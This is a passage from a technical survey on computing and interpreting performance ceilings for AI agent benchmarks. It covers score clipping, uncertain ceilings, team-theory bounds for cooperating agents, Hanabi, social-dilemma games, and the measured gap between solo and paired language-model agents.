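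*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio for the same kind of work. It divides the agent's result by that of an expert whose solution a paying client had accepted, and gives zero for plans that break a rule. Among 11 models, the average quality of valid plans ranged only from 96.9% to 101.0% of the expert's, while the share of valid plans ranged from 45.2% to 88.4%. Grok 4.6 had the highest overall score, 86.55%, and invalid plans accounted for 11.61 of the 13.45 points it lost. The models may optimise nearly as well as experts, or a 1% difference in cost may be most of what separates an ordinary plan from an excellent one. A ratio without a baseline can't distinguish the two cases.

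### What clipping hides

Many benchmarks clip normalised scores to stop a few extreme values from dominating the average. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) describes an early case of such extreme values in the Atari game Freeway. Random play scores close to 0 in Freeway, so dividing by the random score turned ordinary results of 10 to 20 points into thousands.

Deb and Krishnan don't clip scores, so a minority of very bad runs puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro last by mean. Its mean is −0.23, compared with −0.13 for Grok 4.5, but its median is higher, at 0.15 compared with −0.08. DeepSeek also beat the simple rule on 28 of 50 versions of the task, compared with 21 for Grok.

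Clipping low scores would reduce that effect, but it makes a poor result indistinguishable from a disastrous one. Huai and colleagues limit each score to between −1 and 1. Three of their agents averaged exactly −1.000 on the two graph-learning tasks, so without the limit any of them might have scored slightly or far below −1. In the ORAgentBench example, a valid plan costing 1,050 gets the same quality score as a plan that breaks the rules.

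Clipping each run's score at the ceiling can make a perfect agent appear to fall short, because it lowers the scores of lucky runs but leaves unlucky ones unchanged. Suppose a perfect agent scores 0.8 in half of its runs and 1.2 in the other half, for an average of 1. Clipping each run at 1 reduces that average to 0.9. Clipping also hides long-run averages above 1, which show that either the supposed ceiling is too low or the agent has escaped a restriction. The evaluator should find out which.

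*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) recommends clipping scores at the human world record so that every game counts about equally. This is reasonable for a summary if the evaluator also publishes each game's unclipped score.

### Uncertain ceilings

If the ceiling lies somewhere between $L$ and $U$, the normalised score is uncertain too. For a result above the baseline, and with $L$ also above it,

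$$\frac{r-b}{U-b} \;\le\; \text{normalised score} \;\le\; \frac{r-b}{L-b}$$

In the ten-box task, the agent scored 36%, and the volunteers' result and the best simple bound placed the ceiling between 38% and 47.9%. With a baseline of zero, the agent's normalised score is between 0.75 and 0.95, and the true value is 0.90. With the memoryless program's 34.4% as the baseline, the range is 0.12 to 0.45, and the true value is 0.29. A stronger baseline makes the score more informative about skill but also far more sensitive to errors. With the memoryless baseline, an error of one percentage point in the agent's measured success rate shifts the normalised score by 0.18.

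The same thing happens when the reference is an average of simulated runs. Deb and Krishnan report a standard error of 0.2% to 1.8% for their program's average cost. At 1.8%, two standard errors are about $250 in the opening example, so Claude's score of 0.26 could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.29. If only $600 separated the simple rule from the program, the same $250 error would mean that an agent scoring 0.5 could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.86. Deb and Krishnan flag three versions with less than $700 of headroom as noisy. They exclude another version from the averages because the simple rule beat the program, which makes the denominator negative.

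An error in a task's ceiling can't change the order of the agents on that task, because it scales all their scores by the same factor, but it can change their order in an average across tasks. If the ceiling of task 1 is between 40 and 60, X's mean ratio is between 0.55 and 0.70 and Y's is between 0.57 and 0.65. X leads if the ceiling is below 53.3, and Y leads if it is higher.

### Averaging over different kinds of ceiling

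The 26 ceilings of OWE-Bench ranged from exact answers to targets its authors chose, and other benchmarks also mix different types of ceiling. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 text games with hidden rules and divides each score by a reference. It labels 14 references as exact, two as partly proven and four as estimates. Three of the four estimates are for difficult games that count three times as much as the others, so games with estimated references carry a third of the total weight.

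These estimates come either from a search for good play, which can't exceed the ceiling, or from a cap on the score, which can't be below it, so their errors can go in opposite directions. If an agent averages 60% on the four games and their true ceilings are a fifth lower than the references, its overall score should be five points higher. That is more than the 3.9 points between the peak scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the top two models in the main comparison. A shared error moves both models' scores in the same direction, so their order is more reliable than their distance from 100%.

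Even exact ceilings aren't all equally fair, because having to discover the rules can hurt a newcomer's performance more in one game than in another. An evaluator can at least report separate averages for games with exact ceilings and games with estimated ones.

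## How are solo and cooperative ceilings derived?

A team of agents has several ceilings, depending on what its members know and whether they can communicate. Evaluators can use four reference points:

| Ceiling | Who decides |
|---|---|
| $C_{\text{solo}}$ | One member working alone, with only its own information |
| $C_{\text{silent}}$ | A team that agrees on its rules beforehand but can't communicate during the task |
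| $C_{\text{talk}}$ | A team whose members can tell each other anything at no cost |
| $C_{\text{planner}}$ | One planner who has everyone's information and controls everyone's actions |

If all members share a single score, the four usually fall into this order:

$$C_{\text{solo}} \;\le\; C_{\text{silent}} \;\le\; C_{\text{talk}} \;\le\; C_{\text{planner}}$$

Each ceiling is at least as high as the one before it because the less restricted party can copy the more restricted one. A silent team can let one member work while the others do nothing, unless idle members get in the way or use up a shared budget. A team that can talk can choose to say nothing. The planner can order the same actions the talking team would take, as long as it can act in as many places at once and as quickly. When talk is instant and unlimited, the members can pool their information and follow the planner's plan, so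 $C_{\text{talk}}$ and $C_{\text{planner}}$ are equal.

### Two agents and ten boxes

Suppose two agents look for the prize in the ten boxes, with four openings each, and the team succeeds if either finds it. One agent alone succeeds 40% of the time. If both choose independently at random, each misses 60% of the time, so the team succeeds 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. If they agree beforehand that one opens boxes 1 to 4 and the other opens 5 to 8, they succeed 80% of the time, even if they can't communicate during the search.

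No team can do better than 80%, because eight openings reach at most eight boxes. The silent team, the talking team and the planner all have this ceiling. One agent with eight openings also gets 80%, so the whole gain over 40% comes from the larger budget. An evaluator who compares the team with an agent limited to four openings would wrongly credit the gain to teamwork.

The 64% is also the ceiling for two agents that must follow the same rule and cannot divide the boxes between them. Let $p_i$ be the chance that an agent opens box $i$. If the prize is in box $i$, the team finds it with probability $1-(1-p_i)^2$. The ten chances add up to 4, and the average success rate is highest when each is 0.4, which gives 64%. Two copies of one model with identical prompts are in roughly this position. Labeling them "agent 1" and "agent 2" in their prompts would raise their ceiling to 80%.

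Talking matters when the agents know different things. Suppose each agent now has only two openings, and agent A knows which half of the row holds the prize:

| What the agents may do | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| B alone | 20% |
| A alone | 40% |
| Both, without contact | 60% |
| Both, if a message costs A one opening | 70% |
| Both, with free messages | 80% |
| One planner with A's hint and all four openings | 80% |

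In the silent team, B opens one agreed box in each half, and A opens two other boxes in the correct half. Together they open three of the five boxes that could hold the prize. With free messages, B opens both its boxes in the correct half, and they open four of the five.

If sending a message uses up one of A's openings, telling B every time leaves three useful openings, no more than if A never sent one. They do better if B assumes the prize is in the left half unless A sends a message. When the prize is on the left, A sends nothing, B infers the half from that, and they open four useful boxes. When it is on the right, A sends a message and they open three, so the average is 70%. If B can see which boxes A opens, A doesn't need to send messages, and the ceiling is 80%.

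### The theory of teams

Economists worked out the general problem in the 1950s. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, gave the name "team" to a particularly simple form of organisation, as a first step towards a theory of larger ones. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, describes the problem Marschak set. The agents know the probabilities of various facts about the world, $\theta$. Each agent $i$ then receives some information of its own, $y_i$, and makes a decision using a rule $d_i$. The team has to choose all the rules together, in advance, to get the highest expected payoff $u$:

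$$C_{\text{silent}} = \max_{d_1,\dots,d_n} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,u(\theta,\; d_1(y_1), \dots, d_n(y_n))\,\big]$$

The decision $d_1$ can depend on $y_1$ but not on anything the other agents know. A planner can base every decision on all of $y_1, \dots, y_n$.

In Arrow's example, each manager controls one resource and knows only how much of it has arrived. The managers can combine equal amounts of their resources into a joint product or use them separately. Suppose there are two managers, and each receives either 1 or 3 tonnes with equal probability. One tonne of each resource makes a joint product worth $1,000, while a tonne used separately is worth $400.

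A planner who sees both deliveries puts an amount of each resource equal to the smaller delivery into the joint product and earns $1,900 on average. A manager with 3 tonnes who can't see the other delivery risks wasting 2 tonnes by contributing all of it, because the other manager may have only 1 tonne. Arrow proves that the best rule is for every manager to contribute up to a common limit and use the rest separately. Here the limit is 1 tonne, and the team earns $1,800 on average. Contributing everything would earn $1,500.

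Communication can therefore add at most $100. The managers need to say only "one" or "three" to gain it. Arrow recommends comparing such a gain with the cost of providing the information, so the managers should stay silent if telling each other would cost more than $100.

### When one fully informed agent is not an upper bound

Evaluators sometimes give all of a team's information to a single agent and treat its best score as an upper bound for the team. Whether this bound is valid depends on what limits performance. In the box task with the hint, an agent that knows everything but has only two openings succeeds 40% of the time, while the silent team succeeds 60% of the time. The planner's score is an upper bound because the planner has all four openings as well as the hint.

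If the task is to answer a question from ten documents and one agent has time to read them all, it can do anything a team of ten readers could, so its ceiling is a valid upper bound on the team's performance. But in the MASBench game from the earlier section, where the task is to carry wood to a warehouse in 50 rounds, one carrier can make only a limited number of trips even with the whole map, so a team may exceed its ceiling.

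*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this distinction for an idealised transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A single agent can replace any team by taking each member's part in turn, with the same total amount of work up to a constant factor. But the single agent may take much longer, and its context must hold everything the members read.

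Suppose the task is to say whether a string of 1,000 random zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. An agent that needs one step per digit and has only 200 steps can't read the whole string, and if even one digit is unread, both answers are equally likely. Its accuracy ceiling is therefore 50%, even though it has access to all the information. Ten agents can read 100 digits each and then combine their results in pairs, which takes four more rounds. They finish in about 104 steps, within the limit, so their ceiling is 100%.

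Dividing the work among agents doesn't always save time. If one agent knows who Bob's boss is and another knows who the boss's friend is, the team has to find the boss before it can ask about the friend. For questions with $k$ such links, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues show that the number of messages grows in proportion to $k$ in the worst case, with no reduction in the time needed.

They also prove lower bounds on communication. For a large group of tasks, including deciding whether a count is odd or even, the number of messages has to grow in proportion to the number of agents. If a scaffold allows too few messages, no team can solve the task every time, and some of the failures are restriction cost. The bounds only give growth rates for perfect solutions, so an evaluator can't use them to calculate how far the ceiling falls on a particular benchmark. We can calculate the drop for one case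 of the odd-or-even task. If one of the ten agents can't report its result, the others can only guess, and the ceiling falls from 100% to 50%.

### Why team optima are hard to compute

A planner who sees every agent's signal can solve each situation separately, but a team member has to use the same action in every situation that looks the same to it. Suppose each of two agents sees one of ten signals and then picks one of four actions. The planner faces 100 situations with 16 pairs of actions each, so it has to compare 1,600 options. An agent that sees only its own signal has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible rules for choosing an action based on that signal. The two agents' rules have to be chosen together, which makes about 1.1 trillion possible pairs.

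Improving one agent's rule at a time is much faster, but it can get stuck below the best joint score. For example, if two agents score 1 when both press the left button, 2 when both press the right and 0 otherwise, a search that reaches left-left will stay there, because changing either agent's choice alone lowers the score to 0. The score from such a search is therefore only an attained reference, and the true ceiling may be higher.

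*Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* reports that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general team problem NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as the scheduling and routing problems mentioned earlier. This is true even when each agent decides only once, and tasks with repeated decisions include these one-decision tasks as a special case, so they can't be easier in general. Repeated decisions also rule out a single belief state like the one in the two-door task, because team members have seen different things. Each has different beliefs and must also consider what the others may have concluded.

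Some team problems are much easier. Arrow's problem reduces to choosing one number, the common limit. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* shows that linear programming can find the best rules for certain payoffs made of straight-line pieces. For other tasks, evaluators usually have to place the ceiling between a bound and a reference.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game that researchers often use to test teamwork. Two to five players try to lay out cards in order from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, and score one point per card laid. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On a turn, a player can lay a card, discard one, or spend a shared token to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a teammate's hand. The team starts with eight tokens and gets more by discarding. Three wrong plays end the game.

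The maximum score of 25 is only an upper bound, because some deals make it impossible. Each colour has two 2s. If both red 2s are the last two cards in the deck in a two-player game, only one card remains when a player draws the first of them. Playing that 2 means drawing the last card, after which each player gets one more turn. The team can therefore play the red 2, 3 and 4 but not the 5, and it scores at most 24. This happens with one of the colours in about one deal in 245, so this pattern alone barely lowers the average. Other deck orders also make 25 impossible, and even when 25 is possible, the players may not be able to learn enough about their own cards in time.

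*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that specially trained agents have averaged about 24 in two-player games with copies of themselves. If they followed the same rules, the two-player ceiling is between about 24 and 25, though nobody has computed it. The range is wider with more players. A more general program, R3D2, averages at least 20 with two to four players and about 18 with five.

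Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 language models, with ten games for each number of players. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, which is at least about six points below the ceiling for two players. They played at about the level of the lower quartile of 80,699 human games logged on the website BoardGameGeek. The human scores are a looser reference than the ceiling, because people choose which games to log and can notice a teammate's hesitation at the table. The models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so these scores don't show how well the strongest current models play.

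Three different setups gave the models different amounts of help:

| Setup | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Watson | The visible cards and what direct hints have revealed |
| Sherlock | The same, with strategy advice and deductions worked out by the game software |
| Mycroft | The current position and its own notes from its previous turn |

The setups change both the ceiling and the agent's performance. A player who gets a hint about their red cards also learns that their other cards aren't red. The Watson setup leaves this out, and a model without a record of earlier turns can't recover it. Part of the difference between Watson and Sherlock scores may therefore come from a lower ceiling. In the Mycroft setup, a perfect player could keep most of that information in its notes, but o3 scored about 1.2 points lower than with Sherlock, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 3.7 lower.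 Most of those losses seem to come from poor note-taking.

More information didn't always help. Grok-3-mini averaged 14.5 in one five-player deal when its prompt listed the possible identities of each card, and 15.4 without the list. The model may have used the list badly, but with only ten runs of each version, the difference could also be luck.

Ramesh and colleagues describe Sherlock as an attempt to find an upper bound on what language models can do in Hanabi. Its scores are reference points reached in actual play, not proven limits, and another setup beat them in five-player games. In that setup, six agents with different roles helped choose each move. One of them, for example, looked for safe discards.

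The trained agents' 24 points also depend on playing with the right partner. Copies that train together develop private conventions, like the box-openers who divided the row beforehand. Ramesh and colleagues note that such agents do much worse with unfamiliar partners. If a test pairs strangers, the fair ceiling is the best score players can reach without an earlier agreement, which may be well below 24. Language models seem to depend less on private conventions. With the Mycroft setup, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 and teams of Grok-3-mini 14.9, while mixed teams scored in between.

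### When agents want different things

The order of the four ceilings depends on the agents sharing a goal. If each agent has its own score, a planner can still find the highest total, but an individual agent may score more than its share of that total.

Suppose five players have 10 points each and choose how many to put into a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally. A player who contributes $c_i$ ends with

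$$u_i = 10 - c_i + \tfrac{2}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} c_j$$

A player who contributes a point gets back only 0.4 of it, although the group receives 2 points in total. So a player earns the most by keeping all their points, whatever the others do.

| | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five contribute everything | 20 | – | 100 |
| Four contribute everything, one nothing | 16 | 26 | 90 |
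| Nobody contributes | – | 10 | 50 |

The group optimum is 20 points each. The game's only Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own policy, is for everyone to keep their points. The highest score any individual can reach is 26, by defecting while the other four contribute. If the other four keep everything, the individual ceiling is 10. An evaluator must therefore specify how the others play to compute a ceiling for one agent in such a game.

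Economists often set the cooperative reference at a Pareto optimum, an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. The group optimum is Pareto optimal, but so is the outcome with a lone defector, because any change would leave the defector with less than 26. An evaluator who wants the highest total should therefore use that total as the reference.

Better information can also hurt someone when goals differ. Basar and Ho (1974) found that in a market with two competing firms, better information for one firm raises its own average profit and lowers the other's. But in a team, extra information can't lower the ceiling, because the members can agree to ignore it.

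### Two benchmarks with reference points

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six economic games, usually in two groups of five. They scored each result from 0 (the Pareto optimum) to 1 (the Nash equilibrium). Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game later wrote more accurate scientific reports in teams with a shared budget. The association remained after Kumar and colleagues controlled for other factors, including general ability.

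The two ends of the scale mean different things in different games. In weakest-link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort in the group minus their own. If everyone chooses 10, each earns 10, and a player who drops to 6 earns only 6. The best outcome is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, and players can reach it without sacrificing anything if they trust each other to choose 10. Play came close to the optimum 64% of the time in this game, compared with 2.4% in a public-goods game where players lose points by contributing. Success in weakest-link is evidence that a model coordinates well, but little evidence of whether it would give up points for the group.

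The choice of game also affected results far more than the model's size did. Results were 0.52 closer to the optimum on the scale in the weakest-link game than in a game about avoiding a shared disaster, while a tenfold increase in model size brought them only about 0.06 closer.

Two of the published reference points need correcting. In the disaster game, ten players must together contribute 100 points over ten rounds. Kumar and colleagues give the fair share as about 1.25 points per player per round, but their formula gives 100/(10 × 10) = 1. A share of 1.25 would be right for eight players. In the public-goods game, the text divides each group's pot among four members, although the groups have five. With five, a group that puts everything into its own pot earns 20 each, as in the example above, whereas dividing by four would give 25. This second error doesn't affect the scale if its ends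 are contributions of 0 and 10, because neither depends on how the pot is divided.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale in the opposite direction, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four games in which selfish play hurts the group. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points and tested several additions to the games that make cooperation worthwhile, including repeated play with the same players, a mediator that can act for them, and contracts to pay each other for particular actions.

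| Addition to the game | Average payoff | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with new partners each round | 0.23–0.32 | – |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulated population in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

With a score of 0.07, the models lost almost everything they could have gained together, measured against the group optimum. But they were instructed to maximise their own points, and they made few mistakes by that standard, because defecting was the way to do it.

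Repeating a game can change a player's best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues use, mutual cooperation pays each player 2 points a round and mutual defection pays 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. If the partner cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, always cooperating earns an average of 2 × 5 = 10 points, while always defecting earns 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. A selfish player therefore does better by cooperating with this partner, but still does better by defecting against a partner who always defects.

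On this scale, too, an individual player can score above 1. In the five-player game above, the lone defector would score (26 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 1.6 and the others 0.6. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138. Contracts only move points between players, so the part above 1 came from other players. The average over all players can't exceed 1, because no outcome in these four games has a higher total than full cooperation.

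The selection results show how much a model's score depends on its partners. With repeated play, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.588 when it met all six models equally often and 0.788 in the population that selection produced. To measure how far the model falls short as a selfish player, an evaluator would have to fix the mix of partners and compute the best reply to that mix.

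## How far do teams of agents fall short of the same model working alone?

Nobody has computed the cooperative ceiling for most of the tasks that language models work on together, so researchers often compare a team's score with a single agent's. They give one copy of a model the whole problem and record its score, then split the problem between two copies, let them talk, and record the score again. This method needs tasks that a single agent can complete, so it doesn't work with the cooking benchmark *Collab-Overcooked*, which forces its agents to collaborate. As Davidson, Fourney and colleagues point out in *The Collaboration Gap* (2026), when only a team can complete a task, researchers can't separate skill at the task from skill at collaborating.

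The solo score is an attained reference and may be well below the ceiling. The gap between the solo and team scores is therefore the restriction cost plus the team's shortfall minus the solo agent's shortfall, as with the measured cost of a rule in the Craftax experiments. If the two copies can tell each other everything, the restriction cost is close to zero, and the gap measures how much further the team is from perfect play than the solo agent. A team can also beat the solo score. Suppose a model working alone solves 80% of puzzles that a perfect agent would always solve, and misses the rest through careless slips. If two copies catch half of these slips, they solve 90%, and the measured gap is −10 points, although the team is still 10 points below its ceiling.

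### Mazes split in two

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes drawn with text symbols. A model working alone got either the complete map or two copies with different cells hidden. In pairs, each agent got one of these partial copies, and both had to agree on every move. The score is the share of the distance to the goal that the agents covered along a valid route.

About half of the models scored close to 100% when working alone with the complete map. About a third did clearly worse when they had to combine two partial maps, and nearly all did worse again when paired with a copy of themselves.

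| Model, paired with its copy | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-5 worked under the same rules as the others, so the ceiling for a pair is at least 97%. The low scores further down the table are therefore almost entirely shortfall. An agent could copy its partial map into its first message, which would give its partner the whole maze. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, o3 does nearly that, listing every cell with its coordinates and stating where the numbering starts. GPT-4.1-mini, which can also solve mazes alone, describes only the cells around the start.

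Some of the measured gap comes from the grading. GPT-5's few failures were correct routes written in a notation that the grading program didn't recognise. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore the maze, and the program counted this as a failure too. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this lowered the model's score but don't say by how much.

In mixed pairs, the order in which the models spoke often mattered. With GPT-4.1-mini, o3 scored 0.77 when o3 began but only 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini began. The stronger model tended to copy the weaker one's vague style when the weaker one went first. Davidson and colleagues also had o3 write only the opening message before a second copy of the weak model took over, which substantially raised the weak model's score. o3 couldn't have given away the solution in that message because it had seen only half the map.

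Sometimes a pair does better when the weaker model begins, though. GPT-5-mini does much better when paired with a copy of itself than GPT-4.1 does, yet the two together solved 54% of mazes when GPT-4.1 began and 36% when GPT-5-mini began, a difference larger than the margins of error can explain.

### The collaboration tax

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the method to 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models. For a model $M$ and a task $T$, they define the tax as

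$$\text{tax}(M,T) = s_{\text{solo}}(M,T) - s_{\text{pair}}(M,T)$$

where $s_{\text{solo}}$ is the model's average score with the whole problem and $s_{\text{pair}}$ is the average score of two copies with one part each. Each average covers 50 runs. For a pair of different models, the definition uses the solo score of the better one.

A task must meet four requirements. A single agent given the whole problem should nearly always solve it, so that a low score for a pair reflects poor coordination rather than a hard puzzle. Neither agent's part of the problem may be enough to find the answer. A program must be able to score the result. Finally, the agents must be able to describe the same facts in several equally good ways, such as counting rows from the top or from the bottom, so that they have to agree on their terms.

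The puzzles are spatial (such as mazes), relational (such as questions about a family tree), or constraint-based (such as scheduling meetings). As a control, a single agent also received both parts in the same form as the pair did.

| Average score | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both parts | Two agents, one part each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Relational | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
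| Constraint | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Each of the 11 models lost the largest share of its solo score on spatial puzzles and the smallest on constraint puzzles. The average loss across all tasks and models was 28%. If one agent copied its part word for word into a message, its partner would have the same material as the lone agent in the middle column. A pair could therefore score close to 0.70 on spatial puzzles through this copying alone, but the actual pairs averaged 0.43.

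The first requirement doesn't hold for the weaker models. GPT-4o-mini averaged only 0.575 when it had the whole problem, and the average for all models on spatial puzzles was 0.75. Sun and colleagues explain that a low solo score makes it hard to separate failures of coordination from failures to solve the puzzle, but they set aside only two tasks for this reason. The result is clearer for GPT-5, which scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 when working with a copy of itself.

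#### Can the tax be negative?

Sun and colleagues prove that the tax cannot be negative if the solo agent plays optimally. The proof is sound, and uses the same argument that puts a planner's ceiling at or above a team's. But the experiments use the model's actual solo score, and a real model may play far from optimally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both did better in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles. Sun and colleagues say in one place that this violates the inequality, and in another they give the better explanation, that the solo agent wasn't optimal; its shortfall was larger than the pair's.

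The results for mixed pairs contain a second confusion between the definition and the measurements. The definition calls for each member's solo score, but the published table lists 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.869 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose solo scores elsewhere in the paper are 0.994 and 0.945. The text below the table explains that the listed numbers are what each model scored when paired with its own copy. With the correct solo scores, the losses are larger:

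| Pair with GPT-4.1-nano | Score of the mixed pair | Loss as published | Loss from the solo score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 begins | 0.706 | 0.226 | 0.288 |
| GPT-4.1-nano begins, with GPT-5 | 0.756 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 begins | 0.731 | 0.138 | 0.214 |

The main conclusion still holds, since each mixed pair did worse than its stronger member alone. The table also weakens the case for letting the stronger model start, because GPT-5 did better when the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano started, and the order made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

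The models' individual scores guaranteed another of the mixed-pair results. Sun and colleagues divide each pair's score between its members with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each member adds. They report that every member's share was lower than its individual score. With two members, this happens whenever the pair scores less than the sum of their individual scores. In each of these pairs that sum was above 1, and no pair can score more than 1. Two models that scored 0.9 alone and a perfect 1 together would each get a share of 0.5.

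#### A change to the prompt

Sun and colleagues identified four common faults from 700 descriptions of failed conversations. Agents stated facts that neither part of the problem contained, didn't ask for facts they lacked, proposed answers without first combining both parts, or accepted an answer without checking it. In one maze, an agent swapped rows and columns in its own map and reported walls that didn't exist, and its partner carefully checked the route against this incorrect map.

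They then added four instructions to the prompt, one for each fault. Agents had to name the source of every claim, ask their partner a specific question, write out the combined information before proposing an answer, and redo the partner's calculation before finishing. The instructions closed 38% of the gap on average, with a margin of error of 14 points. The effect was largest on constraint puzzles (53%) and smallest on spatial ones (27%).

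The size of the improvement is also uncertain because the main results put the average rise at 0.079, while an appendix puts it at only 0.037 (from 0.402 to 0.439). If the gap was the same size in both calculations, the smaller rise would close roughly 18% of it. The starting score of 0.402 is also far below the average of about 0.62 for all 11 models in pairs, so the test probably used mostly weak models. Stronger models may have less to gain from the same instructions.

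### Two programmers and one codebase

GPT-5 lost almost nothing on the mazes and 6 points on the 32 puzzles, but far more on realistic programming. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. Two agents each add a different feature to their own copy of the same code, and they can message each other at any time. The evaluators then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent adds both features.

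Two GPT-5 agents working together succeeded on about 25% of tasks, as did two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Khatua and colleagues describe this as around 50% lower than the result for one agent working alone. The solo success rate would then be near 50% if they mean a relative drop, or near 75% if they mean percentage points. Across all five models, they report an average loss of 30%.

The tasks allow much better results. For every group of features, the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests. The agents may also divide the work however they like, so one could send its assignment to the other and change nothing itself. The second agent would then face the same task as the solo agent and could match its score, as long as it had enough actions to finish.

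Unlike a single agent, a pair can also fail because its changes don't merge. Even the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflict in 77% of tasks. Messages between the agents made conflicts much less common but didn't raise the success rate. The documentation for CooperBench attributes 42% of failures to wrong expectations about the partner's work, 32% to broken or unverifiable promises and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. An agent might write code that calls its partner's new function without checking what inputs the function takes.

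These results don't show how large the gap is for the strongest current models. Davidson and colleagues published the first version of their study by the end of 2025, and the newest model in any of the comparisons with a solo agent is DeepSeek-V4-Pro. MASBench is more recent, but it compares teams with a planner that sees the whole map. GPT-5's near-perfect maze results suggest that simple puzzles may soon be too easy to distinguish good teams from excellent ones, though the programming tasks still left plenty of room for improvement.

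### When the solo reference collapses

Splitting a problem makes most sense when it is too large for one agent. *SILO-BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents on 30 data-processing tasks. Each agent in a team gets an equal share of the data, while the solo agent gets all of it at once. The total grows with the size of the team. The easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, only require collecting a result from each agent. The hardest, such as sorting, may require information to pass between any two agents.

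| Agents in the team | Easiest tasks: solo | Easiest tasks: team | Hardest tasks: solo | Hardest tasks: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

These figures are for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues call the solo score an upper bound, but it is only what one model achieved. An ordinary program could sort the numbers correctly every time. Given the data for 100 agents, the lone model fails on 80% to 90% of tasks, which leaves a good team ample room to beat it, though none did in these experiments.

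Zhang and colleagues also report the share of the solo score that each team lost. On the easiest tasks, that share grows from 15% for two agents to 50% for a hundred. It grows because the solo score falls so low, even though the gap shrinks from 14.7 percentage points to 10. All the solo scores are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 runs each, so the 10% in the last row may represent only three successes.

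The published team scores are also inconsistent. The two-agent scores in this comparison average about 62% over the three levels of difficulty, but the overall results list 34.4% for two agents using the same model. The solo scores average about 89%, so two agents score either 31% or 61% lower than the solo average, depending on which team score is right.

Teams may also be held to a stricter standard of success. Zhang and colleagues define the success rate as the share of agents with the correct answer, but they count a task as solved only if every agent has it. If the reported figures use the stricter rule, large teams are at a severe disadvantage. For example, if each of 50 agents independently gets the right answer 95% of the time, all 50 would be right in only 7.7% of runs, although a user who asked any one of them would usually get a correct answer.

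Still, the agents clearly caused many of the failures themselves. In 37% of the runs that Zhang and colleagues classified, an agent answered before it had heard from enough of the others. One agent in a team of 100 submitted its answer after contacting only 28 others. In 29% of the runs, agents had received all the data they needed but calculated the wrong result.

### Equal budgets

A team and a solo agent rarely get the same number of tokens, turns and chances to revise. In both studies of split puzzles, the solo agent wrote an answer and could review it once. Pairs could exchange messages for up to 50 turns in one study and up to 50 turns each in the study by Sun and colleagues. The pairs had far more chances to find mistakes but still scored lower. Giving the solo agent the same allowance would probably leave the gap unchanged or widen it.

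Even one review of the solo agent's work can considerably change the measured gap between solo and paired scores. Without the review, Claude Sonnet 4.5's solo score falls from 0.945 to 0.899 while its paired score stays at 0.869, so the gap narrows from 0.076 to 0.030. This contradicts Sun and colleagues' statement that removing the review would, if anything, widen the gap. For GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, the review made almost no difference.

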